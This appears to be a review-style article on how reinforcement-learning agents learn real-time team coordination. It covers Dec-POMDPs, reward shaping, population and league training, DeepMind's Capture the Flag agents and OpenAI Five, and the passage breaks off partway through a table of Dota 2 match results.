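# Real-time team coordination in learned agents: evidence, training cost and generalisation

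## Real-time team play and how agents learn it

Real-time team coordination is the ability of several agents to work towards one goal while each decides what to do in a constantly changing world. An agent here is a program that receives information about its environment, most often a simulated game, and chooses actions. Human footballers and fire crews coordinate in real time routinely. Since 2018 researchers have trained programs to do something comparable by trial and error. The best-known of these beat strong human players at Capture the Flag, in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, and at Dota 2, a battle game between teams of five. *A Comprehensive Review of Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers the field from turn-based games for two agents to real-time games for many. The difficulties it lists are rare rewards, partial views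 of the game, large numbers of agents, the need for teamwork, and the way each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

### Real-time environments

In chess and Go, players take turns, and the position doesn't change while a player thinks. Both players see the whole board.

In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) distinguish turn-based interaction, in which the environment pauses while the agent selects an action, from real-time interaction, in which the environment keeps running. In their real-time model, the agent has exactly one time step to choose, so an action chosen in response to one state takes effect only in the next. A standard learning method performed worse with this one-step delay.

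A newer definition, from *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), measures time pressure by the environment's update interval. When the interval ends, the environment advances using the agent's action if one is ready and a null action otherwise. Shorter intervals increase the pressure, and a long enough interval makes the game turn-based again. Real time is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the agent's speed as well as the game. Schneider and colleagues trained a language model on paused versions of two simple arcade games, Frogger and Snake, and it lost at least 97% of its reward when they tested it at the shortest interval.

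Ramstedt and Pal point out that researchers have often handled real-time problems by pausing the simulator while the agent computes, or by ensuring that the computation takes almost no time. A game can then be real-time for its human players but effectively turn-based for the program. Researchers cannot pause a physical robot's surroundings in this way.

The tasks are also situated, meaning that each agent observes and affects the world from its own position in it. A player facing a wall cannot see a teammate on the other side. Teammates also act at the same time, so no agent can wait to see the others' choices before making its own.

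### Learning from reward

Learning by trial and error in such settings is called reinforcement learning. At every time step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on a screen, and picks an action, such as turning left or shooting. Sometimes it also receives a reward, a number the designers attach to something they want, for example +1 for a goal. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Here it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. A training algorithm adjusts these numbers so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely, without anyone showing the agent the right action.

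The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. A reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing with γ = 0.99, but about 37% with γ = 0.999. For an agent that acts ten times a second, 1,000 steps is only 100 seconds of play, so γ largely determines whether the agent has enough incentive to learn a slow team manoeuvre. Many methods also train a value function, which estimates the future return from a given situation, and use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

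### The team problem

With several agents on one side, the usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of n agents, and a set of states s that the world can be in;
- for each agent i, a set of actions; all the agents' simultaneous actions together form the joint action **a**;
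- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after joint action **a** in state s;
- for each agent i, a set of observations, and a function that gives their probabilities;
- one reward function R(s, **a**), and a discount factor γ or a fixed number of steps.

Each agent has its own policy πᵢ, which may use only that agent's own history of observations and actions. The task is to find the set of policies π₁, …, πₙ that maximises the expected value of the sum of γᵗR(sₜ, **a**ₜ) over all time steps t. The problem is cooperative because the whole team shares one reward, R, and it is hard because the agents' histories are private. By Amato's rough count, an agent with two actions and two possible observations has 2³² (about four billion) policies over five steps, and a pair of such agents has 2⁶⁴ combinations.

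However, we can infer little about any particular game from such worst cases. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined trained agents in 37 widely used test scenarios. In more than half of them, agents that reacted only to the current observation did as well as agents with memory. A team can therefore succeed at a task that is formally a Dec-POMDP without much reasoning about what is hidden.

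A reward given equally to all members of a team, whoever earned it, is a team reward. It removes any motive to compete with teammates, and it makes learning harder, because of credit assignment: working out which agent's which action caused a later reward. Part of the difficulty lies in time. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, the study behind the Capture the Flag agents, describe having to improve thousands of actions on the strength of one final result. The rest lies in the team. An agent that stood in a corner while its partner scored receives the same +1 as the partner, and training will, on that evidence, make standing in corners more probable. One remedy is the difference reward, which *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026)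 writes as

credit of agent i = F(team) − F(team without i),

where F is the team's result. If the team scores three goals with the agent and would have scored three without it, its credit is zero. The catch is the second term, which somebody has to simulate or estimate.

Most work on teams makes learning easier by using information in training that the agents won't have when they play. Amato describes three approaches. A single controller that sees everything and controls every agent could in principle play best, but it needs fast, free and perfect communication, and the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000. Agents that learn entirely on their own avoid these problems, but each one's environment keeps changing as the others learn, for reasons it can't observe. Centralised training with decentralised execution uses full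 information about the game during training, but each agent acts only on what it observes itself. In a common version, the value function takes as input the true state of the game and every agent's action. After training, the designers discard it and keep only the policies.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, suggests how much the extra information can help, although it played alone, not in a team. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues let its value function see the opponent's side of the game during training. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents was 82% with this information and 22% without it.

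### Finding someone to play with

An agent learning a team game needs teammates and opponents for millions of games, which humans cannot supply. The simplest source is self-play, in which the agent plays with and against current or past copies of itself. The opponent is always of the right strength. *TStarBot-X* (2020) notes that once the training program has picked an opponent, the learner can treat it as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods apply.

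A known weakness of self-play is that each new version of an agent can beat the previous one without any overall improvement. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock loses to a version that has learned paper, the next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Playing against a mixture of all earlier versions, known as fictitious self-play, breaks the cycle in theory, but DeepMind found that this did not produce strong StarCraft agents.

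Population training addresses the lack of variety by training several different agents together, so that each meets varied teammates and opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 agents at once for Capture the Flag. They matched players of similar skill because agents learn little from a game whose winner is obvious beforehand.

League training, which began with AlphaStar, is self-play against a maintained pool of past and differently trained opponents. AlphaStar's main agents trained to beat every opponent in the league, and played most often against the ones they lost to most. "Main exploiters" played only against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter needed only one trick that worked, which the main agents then had to learn to counter. The league trained three main agents, three main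 exploiters and six league exploiters. These agents kept adding frozen copies of themselves to the pool, which grew to almost 900 players in 44 days.

All this variety was among the opponents. AlphaStar controlled hundreds of units with a single network and had no teammate to coordinate with. In a team game the pool has to supply teammates too, and an agent that has only played alongside copies of itself has had no practice with other partners.

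### A definition of coordination that can be tested

Researchers use the word coordination for different things. *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) uses an older definition, the management of dependencies between activities, which captures the idea but is hard to measure. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that one agent's behaviour be informed by another's, so a team whose members act independently is not coordinated. This is easier to measure, but it excludes two defenders who agree before the match to take one side each and then need not look at each other again. It can also produce false positives. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one hunter's move predicted the other's, and found that the figure rose whenever both reacted to the same situation,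 even if neither responded to the other.

Coordination is behaviour whose value depends on what teammates are doing. A team coordinates well when its members' behaviours are worth more together than separately. Researchers can test for this by keeping one agent unchanged, changing its partner, and comparing the results.

Take two defenders facing two attackers. A defender who chases an attacker stops that attacker with probability p, and a second defender on the same attacker adds nothing. Chasing attacker A is then worth p if the partner has gone after B, and worth nothing if the partner is already on A. A pair that always splits up stops 2p attackers on average. A pair whose members choose at random will collide half the time and stop 1.5p. (Who takes whom is a mere convention, one of several equally good arrangements that work only if both defenders follow the same one.)

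A fast pair of defenders that does not coordinate can win more matches than a slow pair that does. A slow pair with p = 0.6 that always splits up stops 1.2 attackers on average, while a fast pair with p = 0.9 that chooses at random stops 1.35.

Atif and colleagues' main measure, "the pair beats its parts", can tell such teams apart. They take a trained pair's gain over two random agents and subtract the gain that each member achieves over the same baseline with a random partner. In the defender example, where the baseline is equally fast defenders who choose at random, the slow pair scores 0.3 and the fast pair 0. They applied the measure to pairs of predators hunting prey on a small grid, where one predator could make a capture alone. Predators that had learned from a joint table of the team's actions coordinated no more than those that had learned independently, so training a team centrally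 does not guarantee teamwork. Other measures count particular failures. *Coordination Matters* (2026) proposes to record events such as agents choosing the same task, which is the defenders' mistake.

### Elo and TrueSkill

Most of the evidence from matches comes as ratings. The Elo system, originally for chess, gives each player one number. A player rated D points higher than an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A gap of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was a surprise. When Vinyals and colleagues added both kinds of exploiter to a league of main agents alone, the main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 84%. Ratings are meaningful only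 within the pool of players that produced them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) stresses that Elo also cannot represent cycles. If one player always chose rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, all three would end up with the same rating, and Elo would predict an even chance in games that one side always wins.

*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) describes a rating system, developed at Microsoft for online gaming, that also measures uncertainty about each player's skill. It represents skill as a bell curve with a mean and a width, and the width shrinks as the player completes more games. On the Xbox Live scale, a newcomer starts with a mean of 25, and a gap of about 4.2 points between two players whose skills are well established means that the stronger player wins 76% of the time. TrueSkill can also infer individual skills from team results by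 assuming that a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The sum has no term for teamwork, so players who cover for one another are rated as better individuals. TrueSkill was worse than Elo at identifying evenly matched games between small teams, and Herbrich and colleagues suspected that the additive assumption was the cause, since most of those games were Capture the Flag.

A high rating shows that a team wins, but not whether it wins through teamwork or individual skill. The two pairs of defenders show how easily one can be mistaken for the other. A rating also doesn't show how much computation the training required. Each of the twelve learning agents in AlphaStar's league used 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and few laboratories can repeat an experiment on that scale. Nor does a rating show whether the ability holds outside the training environment, with a stranger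 as a teammate, on an unfamiliar map, or in a robot's body.

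## Matches against people in Capture the Flag

DeepMind released its study of the Quake III Capture the Flag agents as a preprint in 2018, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2019. DeepMind called the agents FTW, short for "For The Win". People played alongside the agents as well as against them, so the study is also relevant to teamwork with strangers.

### The game

Two teams start at opposite ends of a map, each with a flag at its base. To make a capture, a player touches the opposing team's flag, carries it home and runs into their own flag. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players can also tag opponents, which sends them back to their base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which returns to its base if a player from the team that owns it touches it, but can be picked up again by any player from the other team.

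A team can score a capture only while its own flag is at its base. A player who has brought the enemy flag back may therefore have to wait until someone recovers their team's flag, so the value of attacking depends partly on what the teammate is doing.

The agents had roughly the information a human player has. Fifteen times a second, each agent received an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint and chose one of 540 actions, which combine turning, looking up or down, walking, sidestepping, jumping and tagging. It also received the points that the game awards for events such as picking up a flag. It had no map, list of positions or channel for messages, so it could learn about its teammate's plans only from the images and the points.

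Each agent also learned separately, from its own experience. Jaderberg and colleagues did not use centralised training, so, unlike in AlphaStar, no value function had access to the whole state of the game.

A program generated the maps. The indoor maps were flat mazes of rooms and corridors, symmetrical so that neither team had an advantage. Every indoor match used a new maze, so memorising a route was of little use. The outdoor maps were hilly landscapes with boulders and cacti, drawn from a stock of 1,000, of which DeepMind kept ten for testing.

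### How the agents learned

DeepMind trained its population of 30 agents in matches of two against two. For each match, the training program picked one agent at random and then drew three others, with a preference for agents of similar strength. If P is the probability, estimated from Elo ratings, that the first agent beats a given candidate, the candidate's chance of selection was proportional to

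exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6.

Under this rule, a candidate that would lose to the first agent 83% of the time is about one-seventh as likely to be picked as a candidate equal in strength to the first agent. The program then divided the four agents into two teams at random, so an agent's teammate in one match could be its opponent in the next.

The obvious reward, +1 for winning the match and −1 for losing it, gives an agent in the opening minutes practically no incentive to work towards the final result. Each player makes 4,500 decisions in a match, and the reward arrives only after the last of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a reward a minute away counts for about 0.01% of its full value.

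Jaderberg and colleagues therefore rewarded the agents for events during the match. There were thirteen kinds:

- the agent captures, picks up or returns a flag;
- its teammate does one of these;
- an opponent does one of these;
- the agent tags an opponent, who may or may not be carrying the flag;
- an opponent tags the agent, which may or may not be carrying the flag.

Each agent had its own internal reward, a table of how much each event was worth to it. The amounts started at random sizes and changed during training. The designers decided which events were good or bad by setting the signs at the start, and the later changes were too small to reverse them. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's web article on the *Science* version, that the agents learned "from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team had won, but this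 describes only one of the two levels of training.

In symbols, agent i has a policy πᵢ and an internal reward wᵢ, which converts the game points ρᵢ(t) that it receives at step t into a reward. It also has a set of training settings φᵢ, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes with each batch of experience. The inner objective is

J_inner(πᵢ | wᵢ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ(ρᵢ(t)) ],

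and the outer objective is

J_outer(wᵢ, φᵢ | π) = E[ P(agent i's team wins) ],

where π stands for the whole population. E is an average over maps, over the teammates and opponents that the matchmaking supplies, and (in the inner objective) over the chance element in the players' actions.

The inner objective is the usual discounted return, computed from the agent's own reward. Reinforcement learning improves the policy πᵢ on this objective while wᵢ stays fixed. The outer objective is the probability that the resulting policy wins matches, and the program varies wᵢ and φᵢ to increase it. This objective has no discount factor, so a slow manoeuvre that the inner objective gives little weight to still counts if it helps win the match. If rewarding an agent for returning flags makes its team win more often, that reward tends to spread among the agents, even though the benefit arrives minutes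 later.

The agents' internal rewards spread by copying and mutation, a procedure called population based training. The program periodically compared each agent with another by estimating how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the difference was large enough, the program replaced the weaker agent's network, internal reward and settings with copies of the stronger one's. Each inherited number then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. After a mutation, an agent played 1,000 games before it could mutate again, which gave the new reward time to show its effect.

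Accounts of the threshold for copying differ. The preprint gives an estimated win probability of 70%. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* reports that an agent copied another when its chances of winning were less than 70% of the other's, which in a two-sided match means below about 41%.

The estimates assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings, as TrueSkill does. The outer loop therefore favoured agents that won with many different partners, and could not select for a particular pair that happened to play well together.

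Early in training, the agents' internal rewards put a large weight on picking up the opposing flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. Towards the end, the agents also defended their home base more often. Following a teammate, which MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's AI has used teamwork to beat humans at a first-person shooter* gave as an example of the agents' teamwork, was common midway through training but then mostly disappeared.

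According to DeepMind, the agents gave up following their teammates as they learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. This is plausible, because two players in the same place often achieve no more than one would. But an agent might also stay at its home base because its penalty for captures by the other team had grown, whatever its teammate was doing. We can't tell which explanation is right from how often a behaviour occurs.

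### Two timescales and a memory

A player has to react to an opponent within a fraction of a second and remember minutes later where the enemy base was. The FTW agent has two recurrent networks for this. A recurrent network's output depends on both its latest input and a running internal summary of earlier inputs. The fast network updates at every step, and the slow one updates once every τ steps, where τ is between 5 and 20 (a third of a second to 1.3 seconds).

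At each update, the slow network issues a forecast for the coming τ steps. The forecast is a probability distribution, P, over a set of internal variables, z. The fast network produces its own distribution, Q, which also takes account of the newest images, and the agent chooses its action on the basis of a sample from Q. Training maximises

E[return] − D(Q, P),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q departs from P and is zero when they are the same. The fast network thus pays a price for departing from the forecast, and will tend to do so only when new information makes it worthwhile. Jaderberg and colleagues intended this to produce consistent sequences of actions and to encourage the use of memory.

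The agent also has an external memory that it writes to and reads from as it plays. In indoor mazes, it mostly recalled what it had stored while at the entrances to the two bases.

### The tournament with human players

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents on generated maps that the agents had not trained on. They drew the players for each match at random from a pool, so most teams were new combinations. The pool included FTW agents, versions of the agent with some components removed, and the scripted bots that come with Quake III. The bots do not learn, but they have direct access to the map and the full state of the game. The agents also coped in tests that used larger mazes than any in training, or teams of one, three or four.

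Forty people with experience of first-person games took part, in five tournaments of eight players. Each played two practice games against bots and then seven games in random teams, with and against other people, FTW agents and a simpler version of those agents. These games took place in indoor mazes. Nobody told the participants which players were agents, and they were not allowed to talk to one another.

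Pairs of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of people, and no pair of people beat a pair of agents. A person with an agent as a partner beat a pair of agents 5% of the time. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, these mixed pairs captured more flags on average than pairs of people. The agents' Elo rating rose to nearly 1,600, compared with about 500 for an agent acting at random. It passed the rating of the strongest fifth of the participants before training was half over.

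A difference of 16 flags in five minutes is so large that the sample size hardly matters. The 5% figure is less certain, because the 280 appearances (40 people playing seven games each) were spread over many combinations of teammates and opponents.

The agents were clearly better players than people, but they may not have been better teammates. They reacted faster and aimed more accurately, although they still outperformed people when DeepMind reduced these advantages. They may also have been better at finding their way through a maze and bringing back a flag. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that the advantage of mixed teams may come from the agent's individual ability rather than from coordination with its human partner. An agent that ignored its partner and fetched flags by itself would still raise the pair's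 score.

In the tournament, the same people played with both human and agent partners. But anyone does better with a stronger partner, so evidence of coordination would be a result better than the partner's individual strength predicts. The study's ratings cannot show this because they treat a team's strength as the sum of its players' individual strengths.

In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, and PBS reports that most of the teammates they preferred were machines. Prejudice for or against machines can't explain this, because the participants didn't know which players were agents. But people may well call a teammate collaborative because the team is winning.

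Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech who was not involved in the study, objected that the agents were not collaborating as people do. Each agent responded individually to what it observed, whereas human players can check with each other by message or by talking. This is true, but teammates can coordinate without exchanging messages. The tournament rules are a more serious problem for the comparison, because they did not let the human pairs coordinate in their usual way. The agents had spent their whole training learning to play without talking, while the people had two practice games to get used to it.

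### The professional testers

DeepMind removed this handicap in a separate test by letting two professional games testers talk as much as they liked while they looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of FTW agents.

The testers began on a single complex map that was new to the agents. After six hours, the testers were winning consistently. They had played exploratory games to discover the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps, and then coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that this result was in a supplementary document and not in the *Science* article itself.

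DeepMind then went back to generating a new map for every match, and the testers could no longer find a strategy that won consistently. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. IEEE Spectrum's report on the *Science* version gives the same figures, rounded.

The new maps helped the agents in training, by making them learn skills that work in any maze, and in the matches, by keeping the human players from learning the map. When the testers could learn a map, they beat the agents, which did not adapt. "Human-level" therefore fairly describes the agents' play on a map new to both sides, but not over a long series of matches on the same map.

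The testers also did much better on new maps than the tournament pairs, who had won no games against two agents. Talking may explain the difference, but so may the testers' professional experience and their many hours of practice against the same two agents. The experiment does not separate these factors.

### What each component contributed

Jaderberg and colleagues trained four simpler versions of the agent for comparison. They also tested most of the versions on fetch, a variant of the game without opponents in which two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can in a maze that is new to them. None of the agents in the table had trained on fetch.

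| Version | Training partners and opponents | Reward | Timescales | Flags per fetch match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Win, draw or loss only | One | Not reported |
| Self-play with set rewards | Copies of itself | Quake's own points | One | 9 |
| Population with set rewards | Other agents | Quake's own points | One | 14 |
| FTW without the slow network | Other agents | Learned internal reward | One | 23 |
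| Full FTW agent | Other agents | Learned internal reward | Two | 37 |

The version that received only the match result learned nothing, and its rating stayed near that of an agent acting at random. Self-play with Quake's more frequent points, which include six for a capture and one for picking up a flag, produced a competent player, but its rating levelled off below that of the strong human players.

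The fetch results suggest how much the other components add. With no opponents, fast reactions and accurate tagging give no advantage. The full agent nevertheless collected more than two and a half times as many flags as the population version with set rewards, which only equalled the scripted bots' 14. It even did better than a version without the slow network that had trained on fetch and nothing else, which collected 30. (A full FTW agent that trained only on fetch collected 44.)

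Jaderberg and colleagues treat fetch as a measure of how well agents cooperate while navigating, and report that the full agent learned a coordination strategy that the simpler versions did not. But an agent with a better memory for mazes would collect more flags even if it ignored its partner. Separating cooperation from memory would require comparing the pair's total with what each agent collects alone.

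The change from self-play to a population is also hard to interpret, because two things changed at once. The agents got varied partners and opponents, and the program began to tune their training settings by copying and mutation, which it had not done for the self-play versions. Some of the improvement could have come from better settings rather than from more varied partners and opponents.

McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, later varied the number of agents and the number of maps separately. They used a much simpler two-against-two Capture the Flag on a grid, and rated the resulting populations by having them play one another. Agents that trained only with copies of themselves reached an Elo rating of 751. The rating rose to 936 with two agents in the population, 1,042 with four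 and 1,145 with sixteen. At those ratings, the population of sixteen would have an expected score of about 91% against the agents trained only with copies of themselves. Almost half of the rating gain came from adding the second agent.

The number of training maps mattered even more. On maps they had never seen, agents trained on one map were rated 258, against 1,248 for those trained on 100 maps and 1,369 for those trained on 10,000. With about 1,000 training maps, agents performed almost as well on new maps as on familiar ones. On the one map that all the agents had trained on, however, training on 10,000 maps was a small disadvantage. Those agents were rated 1,124 there, while those trained on 100 maps had the highest rating, 1,245. These results support DeepMind's belief that the generated maps helped its agents to generalise, an effect the Quake study had not tested separately.

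### New maps, new partners and other games

The study's best-supported finding is that the agents could play on new maps. However, the test maps came from the same generator as the training maps, so they had the same kinds of rooms, corridors and coloured bases, and differed in layout. A human-designed map with several floors or misleading landmarks would be a different kind of test.

The evidence on new teammates is similar but weaker. The agents played successfully with people, whom they had never met in training, but a strong player can achieve much alone in Capture the Flag. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) notes that population training can produce agents that cooperate with people in competitive team games, yet fails to produce robust partners for people in purely cooperative tasks. It attributes this failure to the shared reward, which encourages agents to play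 the same way, so a population of them ends up little more varied than self-play. If so, the presence of opponents may partly explain the agents' success with people in Capture the Flag.

The matches provide no evidence about other games or rules, since the agents played no others in them. The internal reward is a table of thirteen Capture the Flag events, and a game with different events would need a new table and new training. MIT Technology Review wrote that the system probably could not simply transfer to another scenario. By May 2019, DeepMind had extended its methods to the full version of Quake III, with professionally designed maps, additional equipment and game modes such as Harvester. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that the agents could play several modes and maps competitively and were beginning to challenge the company's own researchers in test matches, but gave no win rates.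 They had carried over the training method, but did not report whether an agent that had learned Capture the Flag could play Harvester without further training.

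## Matches against people in Dota 2 and Honor of Kings

Dota 2 is a more demanding team game than two-a-side Capture the Flag. Each side has five players whose characters have different abilities, and a match lasts about 45 minutes instead of five. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a team of agents trained by OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the agents and their matches. A year after that win, the Chinese company Tencent had similar success in Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type, with more than twice as many characters.

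When OpenAI announced its Dota 2 team in June 2018, it hoped that systems able to master complex video games would be highly general and have uses outside games. The matches are evidence only of how well the agents played Dota 2, and under which restrictions.

### The game

The two teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's. Before the match, each player chooses a character, called a hero, from a pool of 117. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and weak computer-controlled units called creeps constantly march along them towards the enemy. Killing creeps brings gold, which players spend on items that make their heroes stronger. Human teams often let their strongest heroes take most of the gold, so good team play includes leaving gold for teammates.

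Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and all its players share this view.

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 decisions per hero in a match. It received about 16,000 values describing the game, such as the position and health of each visible unit, instead of the screen image. Human players can find nearly all of this information, but they have to move around the map and click on things to get it, while the agents received it all at once.

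### Five copies of one network

A separate copy of the same network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled each of the five heroes. Each copy kept its own memory and chose only its own hero's actions, so formally there were five agents.

However, the five copies received mostly identical observations, because Dota 2 shares vision within a team. Their observations differed in the terrain near each hero, the hero's previous action and a few relative quantities, such as its distance from each unit. Each copy also received an input identifying the hero it controlled.

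The five copies also shared some information from their observations. At every decision, each copy first condensed its observations into a long list of numbers. For the first quarter of this list, the network took the largest of the five copies' values at each position and passed it to all of them. Berner and colleagues added this step so that each copy could respond to things that only another copy had observed. The step amounts to an instant communication channel, which the Capture the Flag agents did not have.

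OpenAI Five was therefore close to a single controller playing five heroes. Such a controller needs fast communication, which OpenAI had because it ran all five copies itself. Each copy chose only its own hero's action, so the system didn't have to choose among every combination of five actions. In the games against the world champions, a hero had on average between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero, so a controller choosing for all five at once would have had more than 10¹⁹ combinations to consider.

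The copies were still decentralised only in that they chose at the same moment, without knowing one another's choices. If a team wanted to choose unpredictably which of two lanes to attack, a single controller could toss one coin for everybody, while five copies that each tossed their own would usually split up. But about 0.13 seconds later each copy could see what the others were doing, so the split need not have lasted long.

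Using the same network for every hero also makes conventions easy. If two defenders run the same network and each knows which hero it is, a rule such as "the first hero takes the attacker on the left" automatically applies to both. OpenAI Five's victories are therefore evidence of a well-integrated team. They are not evidence that its members could coordinate when each knew different things, or when a partner had learned different habits. (OpenAI tried out the latter by letting people play alongside the agents.)

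### Self-play and the choice of opponents

In 80% of training games, the latest version of OpenAI Five played against itself. In the other 20%, it played against past versions so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer faced.

Each past version i had a score qᵢ, and its chance of selection was proportional to e^(qᵢ). When the current version beat it, the training program lowered its score:

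qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N pᵢ),

where N is the number of past versions in the pool and pᵢ is version i's chance of selection. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. Opponents that the current version could reliably beat therefore appeared less and less often. The division by pᵢ compensates for the fact that a rarely chosen version has few chances to lose. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this part of the scheme to AlphaStar's matchmaking, which also favoured difficult opponents.

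OpenAI's pool contained only successive versions of one agent, unlike AlphaStar's league or DeepMind's Capture the Flag population. Most of the variety came from the game, where OpenAI drew both teams' heroes at random and varied their items, starting strength and other properties.

### Team spirit

OpenAI rewarded the agents for winning and for events that experienced players generally consider good, and penalised them for events considered bad. A hero received 5 points for winning and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and lost 1 point for dying. The program subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. It also reduced rewards by 40% for each ten minutes of play, except the reward for winning. Heroes become much more powerful during a match, and the late game would otherwise have dominated the learning.

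A parameter called team spirit, τ, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where ρᵢ is what hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and rᵢ is the reward it learned from. Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 2. With τ = 0, the first hero keeps all 10. With τ = 0.3, it receives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and each of the others receives 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2. The total is always 10.

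The formula also shows when it pays a hero to leave something to a teammate. If it takes a reward of 1 for itself, it receives (1 − τ) + τ/5. If it lets a teammate take a reward of b instead, it receives τb/5. Leaving the reward to the teammate is better for it only if

b > (5 − 4τ)/τ.

With τ = 0.3, the teammate would have to gain more than 12.7 times as much, and with τ = 0.8, more than 2.25 times as much. Each hero's interest is the same as the team's only with τ = 1, when rewards are fully shared and any larger gain is enough.

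Full sharing also makes credit assignment harder, because the other four heroes' rewards are mostly noise to an agent that has not yet learned to fight. OpenAI therefore started with τ = 0.3 and raised it to 1 during training.

Small experiments on early training support this order. Berner and colleagues rated their agents with TrueSkill, on a scale where random play is 0 and the version that beat the world champions is 254. A gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80% of games. Agents without any sharing reached the lowest ratings first, but agents with a team spirit (τ) of 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best late in training, but these experiments did not go that far. When they later trained a second agent from scratch, they raised τ only to 0.8, and that agent won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Play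 at this level therefore did not require complete sharing, although the two training runs also differed in other ways.

In another experiment, OpenAI removed all rewards except the one for winning or losing. The agents learned much more slowly but reached a TrueSkill of 155, against about 100 for a scripted bot that could beat beginners. Berner and colleagues watched the games and judged that these agents played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. In DeepMind's Capture the Flag study, by contrast, the version that received only the match result learned nothing. Rewarding only the team's result can evidently be enough to produce a competent team, but it requires many more training games.

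### How OpenAI Five played

At one stage of training, all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight any opponent who came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. To discourage this, OpenAI assigned each hero to certain lanes during training and penalised it for leaving them, although this made little difference in a later ablation.

The agents continued to favour large group fights. As they improved, they also began to concentrate gold on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. One would expect this from the rising team spirit, but Berner and colleagues did not test whether that was the cause.

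The final version moved heroes between different areas of the map much more often than people do. It was also more willing to attack with a badly wounded hero and to use abilities that recharge slowly. Constantly moving heroes between areas is easier for agents that all know the state of the whole map, so this style may result partly from the shared information rather than from training alone.

Some of the team's decisions followed hand-written rules instead of being learned. These rules controlled which items the heroes bought, the order in which they improved their abilities, and the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. One rule decided who should buy items for the whole team, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. It gave this task to the heroes likely to finish the game with the least wealth, as is traditional among human players, and used the network's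 estimates of each hero's final wealth to identify them.

### The match record

Berner and colleagues list 24 games against strong human teams between June 2018 and April 2019. OpenAI Five won 19 of them, and all five defeats came in August 2018.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Choice of heroes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June 2018 | An internal team and an audience team | 4–0 | Same heroes on both sides |
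| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 | Drafted; the audience drafted in the lost game |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Drafted |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 | Fixed in advance |
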